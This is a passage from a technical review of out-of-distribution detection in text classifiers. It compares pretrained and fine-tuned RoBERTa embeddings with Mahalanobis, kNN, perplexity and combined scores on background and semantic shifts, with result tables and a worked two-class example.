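| Five Yahoo! topics | Five other Yahoo! topics | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 85.7 |

Training on simulated unknowns added at most about one point over an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The second and third rows use the same known topics, but their results differ by about 17 points, far more than any method gained within a row.

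Some of the errors in the second row may come from how the test labels articles. An article about a European election is labeled "Europe", which was not one of the training classes, but it also counts as world news, which was. Software likewise overlaps with science and technology. A detector should not flag such articles just because another editor filed them under a different heading.

Results on images also depend on the test. *COOkeD* (2025) calls inputs near-OOD if only their class is new, and far-OOD if their appearance changes as well, which makes them easier to detect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorted test images by the size of the shift and found that most detectors improve significantly as the semantic shift grows. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded that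 the choice of OOD data affects results more than the choice of method. They consider some benchmarks trivial and others practically impossible, and the overlapping news topics seem close to the impossible ones.

Zhou and colleagues also do not test background shift on its own, where familiar classes appear in an unfamiliar style. Their definition of OOD excludes the pair of SST-2 and IMDB, the other pairs come from different tasks, and the held-out class changes only the meaning. This omission is consistent with their definition, but it means that the average AUROC of 99.5% does not show whether the detector would notice such a shift.

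Chen, Bi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 with cross-entropy alone, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-distribution text. The AUROC was only 69.9% on IMDB reviews, although they are on average about twelve times as long as SST-2 examples. It was 75.5% on customer reviews of products and averaged 91.9% on text from other tasks.

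## Pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning

An SST-2 classifier may struggle to detect IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution because fine-tuning suppressed differences between the two datasets that RoBERTa had learned to represent in pretraining. A detector might therefore do better with the embeddings from before fine-tuning.

### Sorting text by source

In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources: subtitles, medical documents, EU legislation, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged each sentence's last-layer vectors, reduced the dimensionality of the averages, and fitted a mixture of Gaussians without using the sources as labels. They then labelled each cluster with its most common source and counted the sentences whose source matched their cluster's label.

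With five clusters, 87.7% of sentences matched their cluster's domain using BERT-base and 79.1% using RoBERTa-base, compared with 53.7% using averaged word2vec vectors. RoBERTa-large reached 89.9% with 15 clusters. Misplaced sentences averaged 11.6 tokens, compared with 20.5 for all sentences. Many of the mistakes were reasonable. For example, "Viruses and virus-like organisms" came from a legal text but was placed in the medical cluster.

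Aharoni and Goldberg used this to select training data for machine translation. They averaged the embeddings of 2,000 sentences from one source, then ranked a mixed collection of 1.46 million sentences by cosine similarity to that average. When they looked for subtitles, 91.6% of the top 500,000 were subtitles, although subtitles made up a third of the collection. The method is close to distance-based OOD detection, but it aims to keep the familiar text instead of flagging the rest.

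Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) built a detector on the same principle in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. To avoid needing class labels, they measured the Mahalanobis distance from each text to the mean of all ID texts in each of the 12 layers of BERT-base or RoBERTa-base. They gave the 12 distances to a one-class support vector machine, which learned from the ID texts how much to weight each layer.

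The untuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of 99.8% with SST film reviews as ID data and texts from 20 Newsgroups, Multi30K, RTE and SNLI as OOD data. In earlier work by Hendrycks and colleagues, a fine-tuned RoBERTa using MSP averaged 88.7% across the same four OOD sources and a fifth.

The same method did much worse on the out-of-scope queries of CLINC150. Its AUROC was 78.6%, while Podolskiy and colleagues had reached 98.4% with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. For example, Xu and colleagues' method accepted the query "what oil is best for chicken", which resembles the recipe requests that CLINC150 covers. Scaling by the covariance helped a lot with these subtle differences. Using Euclidean distance instead lowered the AUROC to 56.9% on CLINC150, but only to 99.5% on the film reviews.

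Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa without class labels. They continued its pretraining on the ID queries, then trained it to distinguish those queries from sentences in books and Wikipedia. Together, these steps raised the AUROC on CLINC150 to 84.4%. The second step uses outside text as negative examples, so this version does not learn from ID data alone.

### Before and after fine-tuning

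Xu and colleagues applied distance-based OOD detection directly to a pretrained language model two years before Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), who say in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* that to the best of their knowledge they are the first to do so. Uppaal and colleagues cite the earlier paper, but as an example of the usual practice of fine-tuning first. Ren and colleagues had also measured Mahalanobis distances in an untuned BERT. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* added a systematic comparison of the same network before and after fine-tuning, under several kinds of shift.

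They call their method "zero-shot" because it doesn't update the network's weights. It still needs in-distribution examples, either to compute the class means and covariance for the Mahalanobis distance or to serve as neighbours for kNN. A bank could skip the fine-tuning but would still have to collect and embed its customers' messages.

The network was RoBERTa-base, and the embedding was the vector of the start token just before the classification head. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned it for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, in three ways:

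- with cross-entropy
- with task-adaptive pretraining, which first continues the prediction of hidden words on the ID texts and then uses cross-entropy
- with cross-entropy plus the supervised contrastive loss

They tested nine pairs of ID and OOD data. For the last pair, they divided the topics of NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost headlines, into two groups and used one as ID and the other as OOD. They kept similar topics such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" in the same group. The table gives the FAR95 in per cent, with cross-entropy as the fine-tuning loss.

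| ID data | OOD data | kNN, untuned | kNN, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.0 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 16.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.9 | 29.2 | 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
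| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory | 0.0 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150, out of scope | 0.0 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 21.0 | 74.1 | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| NewsCategory | Held-out topics | 84.5 | 46.5 | 93.9 | 46.7 |

With newsgroup posts as ID data, the untuned network detected OOD text almost perfectly. On RTE, its FAR95 with the Mahalanobis distance was 0%, compared with 24.8% after fine-tuning with the supervised contrastive loss, the best of the three fine-tuning losses. Uppaal and colleagues also tested the contrastive method of Zhou and colleagues. With the same distance, its FAR95 was 0.5% on Multi30K and CLINC150, but 31.2% on RTE and 38.3% on NewsCategory.

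The seven newsgroup tests, which Uppaal and colleagues classify as semantic shifts, are cross-task shifts, because style and length change along with the topic. Untuned RoBERTa easily distinguishes CLINC150's one-line requests from newsgroup posts, but Xu and colleagues found that it often fails to distinguish unsupported requests from supported ones. IMDB was the only OOD source that the untuned network did not detect perfectly, and its reviews are the closest in length to newsgroup posts. Length may therefore partly explain the network's success on the other six.

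The shift from IMDB to SST-2 is a background shift. The untuned network with the Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.4% of the SST-2 excerpts as in-distribution, while the fine-tuned one accepted 61.8%. The ranking would reverse under Zhou and colleagues' definition of OOD, because every flagged excerpt would be a false alarm.

On the held-out news topics, fine-tuning lowered the FAR95 of kNN from 84.5% to 46.5%. The Mahalanobis distance was nearly useless without fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 55.0%.

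The fine-tuned figures in this last row may be for a different loss. In the paper's main table, all eight numbers for cross-entropy on this test are identical to those for the supervised contrastive loss, probably because of a copying error. In the appendix's epoch-by-epoch results, the FAR95 of kNN after ten epochs is 48.9% for cross-entropy and 46.5% for the contrastive loss. Both are far below 84.5%, so the conclusion is the same with either figure.

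Uppaal and colleagues trained each model only once. They present a few results as averages of three runs, but these match the single-run figures to the last digit, so they don't show how much the results vary between runs. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 points or more between fine-tuned and untuned models, but it could explain many of the small differences between the three losses.

### Unseen classes in other pretrained models

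Detectors that use embeddings from larger pretrained models can also miss a new class in a familiar dataset. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) computed embeddings with BERT, language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's embedding models, without fine-tuning any of them on the ID texts. They then fitted ten detectors to each set of ID embeddings. When they held out the newsgroup for items on sale, the detectors' average AUROC ranged from 47% to 72% across embeddings. With positive IMDB reviews as ID data and negative ones as OOD, it ranged from 44% to 56%.

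Some unseen classes were much easier to detect. Xiao and Fan also used one class of Wikipedia entries from the DBpedia dataset as ID data and four others as OOD data, and the averages over ten detectors ranged from 63% to 98%. Pretrained embeddings can separate topics without fine-tuning if the topics are different enough. These averages understate how well the best detectors perform.

*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast between spam and hate speech. Spam formed compact clusters, and the best combination of embedding and detector detected email spam with an AUROC of 96%. Hate speech was scattered among ordinary messages, and the AUROC rarely exceeded 60%. However, about 3% of the texts used to fit these detectors were anomalies, so the detectors did not learn from ID text alone.

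### One cluster per dataset, then one per class

Uppaal and colleagues explain their results by how the embeddings are arranged. For each ID dataset, they measured dispersion (the average angle between the mean embeddings of two classes) and compactness (the average angle between an embedding and the mean of its class). The next table compares the untuned network with the same network after one epoch of fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

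| ID data | Dispersion, untuned | Compactness, untuned | Dispersion, one epoch | Compactness, one epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5° | 4.3° | 91.0° | 19.6° |
| IMDB | 0.6° | 6.1° | 87.0° | 21.8° |
| NewsCategory | 3.1° | 9.2° | 88.7° | 33.9° |

In the untuned network, a newsgroup post lies an average of 4.3° from the mean of its own group, while the means of two groups are 1.5° apart. The groups therefore overlap almost completely and form a single tight cluster. Texts from another source form a separate cluster, so any reasonable measure of distance can detect them. But headlines on a held-out topic fall in the same cluster as the other headlines, because they come from the same site and share its style.

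After one epoch, the class means were nearly perpendicular. The embeddings had also moved further from their own class means, but this increase was small compared with the new distance between classes. Nine more epochs tightened the newsgroup clusters to about 14°.

Uppaal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned network does not fully map an out-of-distribution text to any known class, and instead places it between the clusters of the most similar classes. A sentence about an election, for example, might end up near the newsgroups on politics, even though its style clearly differs from that of a newsgroup post. Fine-tuning does not reward the network for preserving such differences in style, because they do not help to classify newsgroup posts.

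The same rearrangement makes held-out topics easier to detect, because spreading the known topics apart opens up space between them, and some of the new headlines fall into it. Uppaal and colleagues measured this with ID–OOD separability, the average angle from an OOD text to the nearest class mean minus the same average for ID texts. For the held-out topics, separability rose from 0.1° before fine-tuning to 12.2° after one epoch of cross-entropy training.

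This average can rise while detection gets worse. With IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD, separability rose from 8.4° after the first epoch of cross-entropy to 15.8° after the tenth, yet the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 95.1% to 89.3%. The average gap can grow even as more OOD texts move into a cluster of ID texts, where a detector misses them. The Mahalanobis distance also depends on the embeddings' lengths and covariance, which angles leave out.

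The clusters also affect the choice of k for kNN. With a network fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, detection remained good until k reached 400 to 600, roughly the number of training posts in a group. Beyond that, the k-th neighbour of a familiar post lies outside the post's cluster, so it is almost as far away as the k-th neighbour of an unfamiliar text. The untuned network had no such limit, because all its ID embeddings are in one cluster.

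### Stopping early

Detection of text from other sources became much worse in the first epoch of fine-tuning and continued to decline after that. The table shows the FAR95 of the Mahalanobis distance, in per cent, on three tests during fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The classifier's accuracy on ID data is in brackets.

| Epochs | IMDB against SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups against RTE | NewsCategory against held-out topics |
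| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4 (50.0) | 0.0 (5.3) | 93.9 (5.0) |
| 1 | 25.4 (93.8) | 22.1 (79.1) | 62.6 (74.5) |
| 3 | 34.4 (93.7) | 22.9 (84.0) | 54.7 (84.2) |
| 5 | 47.8 (92.7) | 24.3 (84.3) | 52.5 (87.2) |
| 10 | 61.8 (93.9) | 28.5 (85.8) | 47.9 (89.0) |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means ending training before detection gets much worse. The case for it is strongest with IMDB, where the nine epochs after the first raised the FAR95 from 25% to 62% without making the classifier more accurate. A developer could have decided when to stop without any OOD examples, by ending training once accuracy on held-out reviews levelled off.

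On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one epoch would have lowered the FAR95 on RTE by about 6 points, but it would also have lowered accuracy by almost 7 points. On the held-out news topics, stopping early would have made both accuracy and detection worse, at least with the Mahalanobis distance. With kNN, the FAR95 hardly changed between the first epoch (48.1%) and the tenth (48.9%). A rule based on accuracy alone would have continued training in both cases, which is the wrong choice for detecting text from other sources, though it suits unseen topics.

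Early stopping also recovers only part of the lost detection performance. After a single epoch on IMDB, the detector accepted a quarter of the SST-2 excerpts, compared with one in 250 before fine-tuning.

On the IMDB test, the AUROC of MSP, which measures the classifier's confidence, rose from 69.9% after the first epoch to 78.1% after the tenth, while the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell. The Mahalanobis distance still had the higher AUROC throughout, so the rise in MSP did not justify continuing training.

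### Training only the head

Another way to protect the embeddings is to freeze RoBERTa's weights and train only the classification head. Detection is unaffected because the embeddings don't change, but Uppaal and colleagues found that accuracy was much lower. On 20 Newsgroups, a head trained for 100 epochs reached about 61%, while training the whole network for ten epochs gave 86%. Both figures are for task-adaptive pretraining, the most accurate of their three approaches.

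This may be because training was too slow to build up the large weights the head needs. The mean embeddings of the 20 newsgroups are only about 1.5° apart in the original network, and it takes large weights to turn such small differences into clearly different logits. Uppaal and colleagues list only one learning rate, 0.00001, which is normal for fine-tuning a whole pretrained network but very low for training a new head. If they used it here as well, a higher rate might have closed part of the gap.

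The bank could classify messages with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and use a pretrained copy without fine-tuning for detection, but it would have to run both networks on every message. The pretrained copy would be good at flagging a pasted film review. The fine-tuned network's embeddings would probably work better for flagging a question about a topic the bank doesn't cover, such as pensions, when it is written in the same style as the questions the bank does cover.

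## Why fine-tuning hides some shifts and reveals others

A bank wants its classifier to assign the label "lost card" whether a customer reports the loss in a chat message or a formal letter. As the classifier learns to treat the two alike, its embeddings of them may become more similar. A detector that uses these embeddings could then fail to flag the formal letter as out-of-distribution, even if it flags questions about pensions.

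### Classifier confidence and text likelihood

Arora, Huang and He derive a version of this problem from their division of a text x into semantic features s and background features b. They assume that the two are independent and that b does not depend on the class y. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class is then

p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor p(b | y) has the same value for every class, so it cancels. A classifier that had learned these probabilities perfectly would be exactly as confident about the letter as about the chat message, and MSP could not separate them. The probability of the text itself, p(x) = p(s) p(b), depends on both kinds of feature.

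To compare the two approaches on real text, they took MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and perplexity from GPT-2, a language model of similar size that predicts each token from the ones before it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the ID texts without using the labels. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

and a higher value means a less familiar text. The division by T is essential. Suppose GPT-2 gives each token of a 230-token review a probability of 10%, and each token of a 19-token review 5%. The total log-probabilities are about −530 and −57, so the long review looks far less familiar although its words were easier to predict. With IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data, the undivided log-probability had an AUROC near zero.

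The table shows the AUROC for seven of the 14 pairs. The last column gives the change in the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points, from ID to OOD texts.

| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five HuffPost topics | 36 other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| Four DBpedia classes | Ten other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
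| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| MultiNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

MSP was better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 background shifts. The exception was MultiNLI against RTE.

MSP mainly detected the background shifts that caused errors. Its AUROC was between 76% and 86% on the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, and between 45% and 67% on the other seven. High confidence is appropriate when the classifier is still right, so many of these missed detections may be correct behaviour.

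Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and some unfamiliar texts are very predictable. When Arora and colleagues used MultiNLI pairs with "and true is true" appended five times to the first sentence, the AUROC of perplexity was only 20%, because repetition is easy to predict. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on tweets and got an AUROC of 35% on Wikipedia comments. Ordinary prose may be easier to predict than tweets, even for a model fine-tuned on tweets.

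### Eight pairs of datasets

Chen and colleagues tested distances between embeddings, which Arora and colleagues had not. They compared RoBERTa-base before and after fine-tuning, with five random seeds, on four background shifts and four semantic shifts. Two of the background shifts come from toxicity detection, where a classifier labels tweets or Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless.

The table gives the FAR95 in per cent. "Tuned" and "untuned" refer to the Mahalanobis distance in the fine-tuned network and in the original one. The third column gives the average number of tokens per ID text and per OOD text.

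| ID data | OOD data | Length | MSP | Tuned | Untuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 19 / 230 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 230 / 19 | 79.2 | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | 17 / 68 | 89.8 | 88.5 | 44.4 |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | 68 / 17 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 73.7 |
| **Background average** | | | 88.9 | 81.0 | 29.9 |
| Five HuffPost topics | Other topics | 30 / 29 | 72.2 | 58.2 | 90.1 |
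| Four AG News topics | Other topics | 23 / 21 | 85.1 | 64.1 | 87.6 |
| ROSTD | Unknown intents | 7 / 7 | 51.2 | 1.1 | 31.3 |
| CLINC150 | Out-of-scope queries | 8 / 9 | 19.1 | 12.3 | 73.3 |
| **Semantic average** | | | 56.9 | 33.9 | 70.7 |

Fine-tuning made the Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting all four background shifts and better at detecting all four semantic shifts. The kNN distance followed the same pattern on every pair. Its average FAR95 rose from 28.7% to 81.0% on background shifts and fell from 63.9% to 32.8% on semantic shifts.

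Li and colleagues call it "fundamentally flawed" to detect OOD inputs with a model trained only to tell ID classes apart, but this seems too general for networks that start from broad pretraining. On semantic shifts, training on the known classes more than halved the share of inputs from unknown classes that the detector accepted. The background shifts do fit their claim, since the fine-tuned network was close to chance on three of the four pairs.

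### The two-class example after fine-tuning

The two-dimensional example with class means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) shows both effects if the horizontal coordinate represents a message's intent and the vertical coordinate its style. Each class has a variance of 1 in both directions, and the detector flags squared distances above 5.99. A lost-card letter at (2, 5) has a squared distance of 25, so the detector flags it. A pension question in the usual chat style might lie at (0, 0), halfway between the two known intents. Its squared distance would be 2² = 4, so the detector would accept it.

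Suppose fine-tuning discards the vertical coordinate, which does not help separate the classes, and pulls familiar messages towards their class means until their standard deviation is 0.2. With one coordinate left, the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar messages is 1.96², or about 3.84.

| Input | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost-card letter | 25 (flagged) | 0 (accepted) |
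| Pension question | 4 (accepted) | 2² / 0.2² = 100 (flagged) |

The letter now lies exactly on a class mean, so the detector misses it. The pension question is easy to detect as long as fine-tuning leaves it between the clusters. If fine-tuning moved it into one of them, the detector would miss it too.

Shrinking the vertical coordinate alone would not hide the letter, because rescaling a coordinate does not change the Mahalanobis distance. Neither does any other invertible linear map A, because it also changes the covariance from S to ASAᵀ, which cancels its effect on the distance.

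Fine-tuning could, however, mask the coordinate with new variation. Suppose it multiplies the vertical coordinate by 0.01, which leaves the letter 0.05 above the mean, and also adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance becomes 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101, and the letter's squared distance drops to 0.05²/0.0101, or about 0.25. The detector then accepts the letter, even though the embedding still contains a trace of the style.

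Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the kNN distance depends on scale. If fine-tuning had only shrunk the differences in style, the Mahalanobis distance should therefore have remained much better than kNN on background shifts. But both accepted 81% of the OOD texts, which suggests that fine-tuning removed or obscured the differences.

The general name for this problem is feature collapse. It also occurs outside text classification, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show for networks that feed their features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty. Without constraints, training pushed inputs far from the training data towards the features of training examples. They propose a constraint that approximately preserves distances, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*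 (2021) also describes. For inputs x₁ and x₂ and a network f, it has the form

K_L d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U d(x₁, x₂)

where d is a distance between inputs and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound rules out discarding the vertical coordinate, since (2, 5) and (2, 0) would then get the same embedding. Applying this to text requires a sensible choice of d, which is difficult. "Freeze my card" and "unfreeze my card" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while a chat message and a formal letter can make the same request with hardly any words in common.

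### Reading length and word order from the embedding

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes general linguistic information that does not help with the classification task. They tested this by probing, which means training a small classifier (the probe) to predict some property of a text from its embedding. If the probe predicts accurately, the embedding contains information about that property in a form that a small classifier can extract.

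Chen and colleagues saved copies of RoBERTa while fine-tuning it to classify SST-2 reviews. They probed each copy for sentence length and for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, using 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences per probe. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy on SST-2 tended to rise, while both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews gradually fell. They report similar trends on the other background shifts.

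This is a correlation over the course of training, and anything else that changes steadily during fine-tuning would also correlate with detection. Sentence length is a plausible cause for this pair, because IMDB reviews are much longer than SST-2 reviews. Sensitivity to swapped words is a less plausible cause, since both datasets contain ordinary English sentences. The second probe may only reflect that fine-tuning changes the embedding in many ways at once.

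Other probing studies differ on how much information fine-tuning removes. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) used 68 probing tasks and found that BERT tended to encode the properties less precisely after fine-tuning. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) used edge probing, which tests for grammatical and similar relations between parts of a sentence, and found that fine-tuned models kept most of the linguistic concepts from pretraining. A network might keep such information in the vectors of individual words but lose it from the start-token vector, the only one these detectors use. Even information that a probe can read may be useless to a detector, because the probe learns how to extract it from labelled examples that the detector doesn't have.

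The benchmark of Baran and colleagues includes shuffled headlines, which test sensitivity to word order without probes. When the words came from known topics, none of the eight scores detected the shuffled headlines with an AUROC above 68%. These headlines had the same lengths as the real ones, so length could not help. Baran and colleagues conclude that the model still tends to behave like a bag-of-words classifier. They did not test an untuned RoBERTa, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

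### Preserving the pretrained features

If losing pretrained features causes the poor detection, methods that preserve those features should reduce the damage. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- RecAdam, a training algorithm designed to make the network forget less of its pretraining
- a learning rate ten times higher for the classification head than for the rest of the network
- training the head alone first, then the whole network

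At the start of fine-tuning, a new head has random weights, so its early errors can change the network's features in arbitrary ways. The third method trains the head first, which should make these changes smaller. The table shows the average FAR95 of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Network | Background shifts | Semantic shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
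| RecAdam | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Higher learning rate for the head | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Head first, then whole network | 60.3 | 41.6 |

All three methods helped with background shifts. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because Chen and colleagues changed the training and detection changed as predicted. But training the head first recovered only about 40% of what fine-tuning had lost on these shifts, and the other two methods recovered less than 10%. Chen and colleagues report no probing results for these networks, so it is not certain that the methods worked by preserving features such as length.

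Training the head first made semantic shifts harder to detect, as one would expect if there is a trade-off between the two kinds of shift. The other two methods slightly improved detection of both, so it seems possible to avoid some of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning without making semantic shifts harder to detect. The margin loss of Zhou and colleagues, which pushes known classes apart, also balanced the two better than ordinary fine-tuning, with a FAR95 of 51.7% on background shifts and 37.6% on semantic ones.

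### Combining the two networks

Since neither network detects both kinds of shift well, Chen and colleagues combine their distances in a score called GNOME. They first standardise each distance, using its mean μ and standard deviation σ on ID validation texts, and then take the average:

GNOME score = ½ [ (M_pre − μ_pre)/σ_pre + (M_ft − μ_ft)/σ_ft ]

M_pre and M_ft are the Mahalanobis distances in the pretrained and the fine-tuned network. In the two-class example, the squared distance of familiar messages has a mean of about 2 and a standard deviation of 2 before fine-tuning, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2 afterwards. The lost-card letter gets standardised distances of (25 − 2)/2 = 11.5 and (0 − 1)/√2 ≈ −0.7, which average 5.4. The pension question gets 1 and 70, which average 35.5. A typical familiar message scores about 0, so the combined score detects both inputs.

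On the eight real pairs, GNOME averaged a FAR95 of 36.5%, against 50.3% for the untuned network and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. The best earlier method in the comparison, the margin loss with the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 44.6%. In two cross-task tests, where meaning and style change together, GNOME averaged 13.0%, against 17.9% for the untuned network. That gain came entirely from the test with SST-2 as ID data, because both methods accepted almost no OOD text when 20 Newsgroups was the ID data.

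GNOME runs a second network on every message. Averaging two fine-tuned networks takes similar computation, but it lowered the FAR95 only from 57.4% to 56.1%, and averaging five lowered it only to 55.4%. GNOME's benefit therefore comes from the pretrained features, not from using more than one network.

When only one kind of shift occurs, the average does worse than the better network alone. GNOME's FAR95 was 36.9% on background shifts, 7 points higher than the untuned network's, and 36.1% on semantic shifts, 2 points higher than the fine-tuned network's. If a text's distance is unusual in only one network, averaging halves that distance's contribution to the score. Developers who know which shift to expect could give one network more weight, but they cannot tune the weights without OOD examples.

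Without standardised distances, the FAR95 rose to 44.0% on background shifts and fell to 33.3% on semantic ones, probably because the distances from the fine-tuned network were larger or more variable and so had the most influence on the average.

### How much of the effect is text length

In all four background shifts, the average text in one dataset is at least four times as long as in the other. In the semantic shifts, the averages differ by at most two tokens. Length therefore confounds any comparison between the two kinds of shift, because it helps a detector only on the background shifts. A detector that only counted tokens could separate most IMDB reviews from SST-2 reviews, so the untuned network's near-perfect result on that pair is weak evidence that it is sensitive to style.

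The results on toxicity detection suggest that length matters a great deal. Tweets average 17 tokens and Wikipedia comments 68, a much smaller ratio than for the film reviews, and many Wikipedia comments are probably no longer than a tweet. The untuned network accepted 44% of the Wikipedia comments as ID when tweets were the ID data, and 74% of the tweets when the roles were reversed. Fine-tuning made these results worse by 44 and 23 points, compared with 91 points for IMDB reviews against SST-2.

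*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which examines fake-news and sarcasm classifiers, recommends a length-controlled test to check whether a good result depends on text length. Researchers could run one here by cutting IMDB reviews to the length of SST-2 excerpts and repeating the comparison before and after fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test.

Arora and colleagues came closer to isolating the background by appending passages to SST-2 reviews, using Wikipedia for the ID texts and online comments for the OOD texts. The passages ranged from 25 to 200 words. Perplexity detected the difference better as the passages grew longer, and it responded more strongly than MSP. So a language model can pick up a change of background when length is not the main difference. But the experiment did not test distances between embeddings, so it cannot show how much of the untuned RoBERTa's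 advantage would remain.

### Other networks and training runs

The trade-off also appeared in two other pretrained models that Chen and colleagues tested, although its size varied. The table gives the FAR95 of the Mahalanobis distance, with background shifts before the slash and semantic shifts after it.

| Model | Untuned | Fine-tuned | GNOME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 60.6 / 75.0 | 85.1 / 33.1 | 65.4 / 36.6 |
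| RoBERTa-base | 29.9 / 70.7 | 81.0 / 33.9 | 36.9 / 36.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.7 / 83.6 | 83.3 / 34.6 | 54.1 / 35.8 |

Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large accepted about twice as many background-shifted texts as RoBERTa-base. The FAR95 of 29.9% is therefore a good result for one model and not typical of pretrained transformers. Fine-tuning brought the three models' results much closer together, to within about 4 points of each other on background shifts and 2 points on semantic shifts.

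The choice of embedding also matters. Chen and colleagues replaced the start-token vector of the untuned RoBERTa-base with an average over all tokens in the first and last layers. Its FAR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% on semantic shifts but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shifts. Part of the untuned network's weakness on semantic shifts had therefore come from relying on the start token, although the fine-tuned network was still better on them. With this change, the untuned network's overall average FAR95 was 41.8%, better than the 44.6% for the margin loss.

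How much fine-tuning hurts detection also varies between studies. With IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD data, Chen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 86.1% for the kNN distance in a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, while Baran and colleagues measured 97.8%. The two groups used different training schedules and kNN settings, and neither study shows which difference caused the gap.

Newer pretrained models may need fine-tuning less. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) averaged each text's token vectors from an untuned network and measured the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the mean of all ID texts. On CLINC150, the AUROC was 79.1% with BERT, 85.6% with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and 90.3% with the 4-billion-parameter version. With SST film reviews as ID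 data and texts from other sources as OOD data, BERT reached 96.5% and the larger Qwen3 95.1%, so the improvement was specific to the semantic shift in CLINC150.

Barkley and colleagues conclude that such detectors rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. But for text, they compare the detectors only with methods that adapt BERT without class labels, the best of which reached 82.1% on CLINC150. Podolskiy and colleagues had already reached 98.4% by fine-tuning a much smaller RoBERTa on the labelled intents. Larger models have narrowed the gap on unknown intents, but a bank with labelled messages would still detect more of these intents by fine-tuning.

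## Signals in intermediate layers and single tokens

RoBERTa-base computes twelve layers of vectors for every token, so a 20-token message produces 240 vectors. Many detectors use only one of them, the last-layer vector of the start token. Fine-tuning can remove differences in length or style from that vector, but the other vectors may still represent them. If so, a bank could detect a formal letter without running a second, untuned copy of RoBERTa.

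The lower layers are a natural place to look for signs that a text is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) compared the vectors of training texts before and after fine-tuning and found that they changed much more in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

### Averaging the layers

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, introduced a detector called TRUSTED, which combines the layers before it computes a score. It starts by averaging a text's vectors z₁ to z_L from all L layers:

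z̄ = (z₁ + … + z_L) / L

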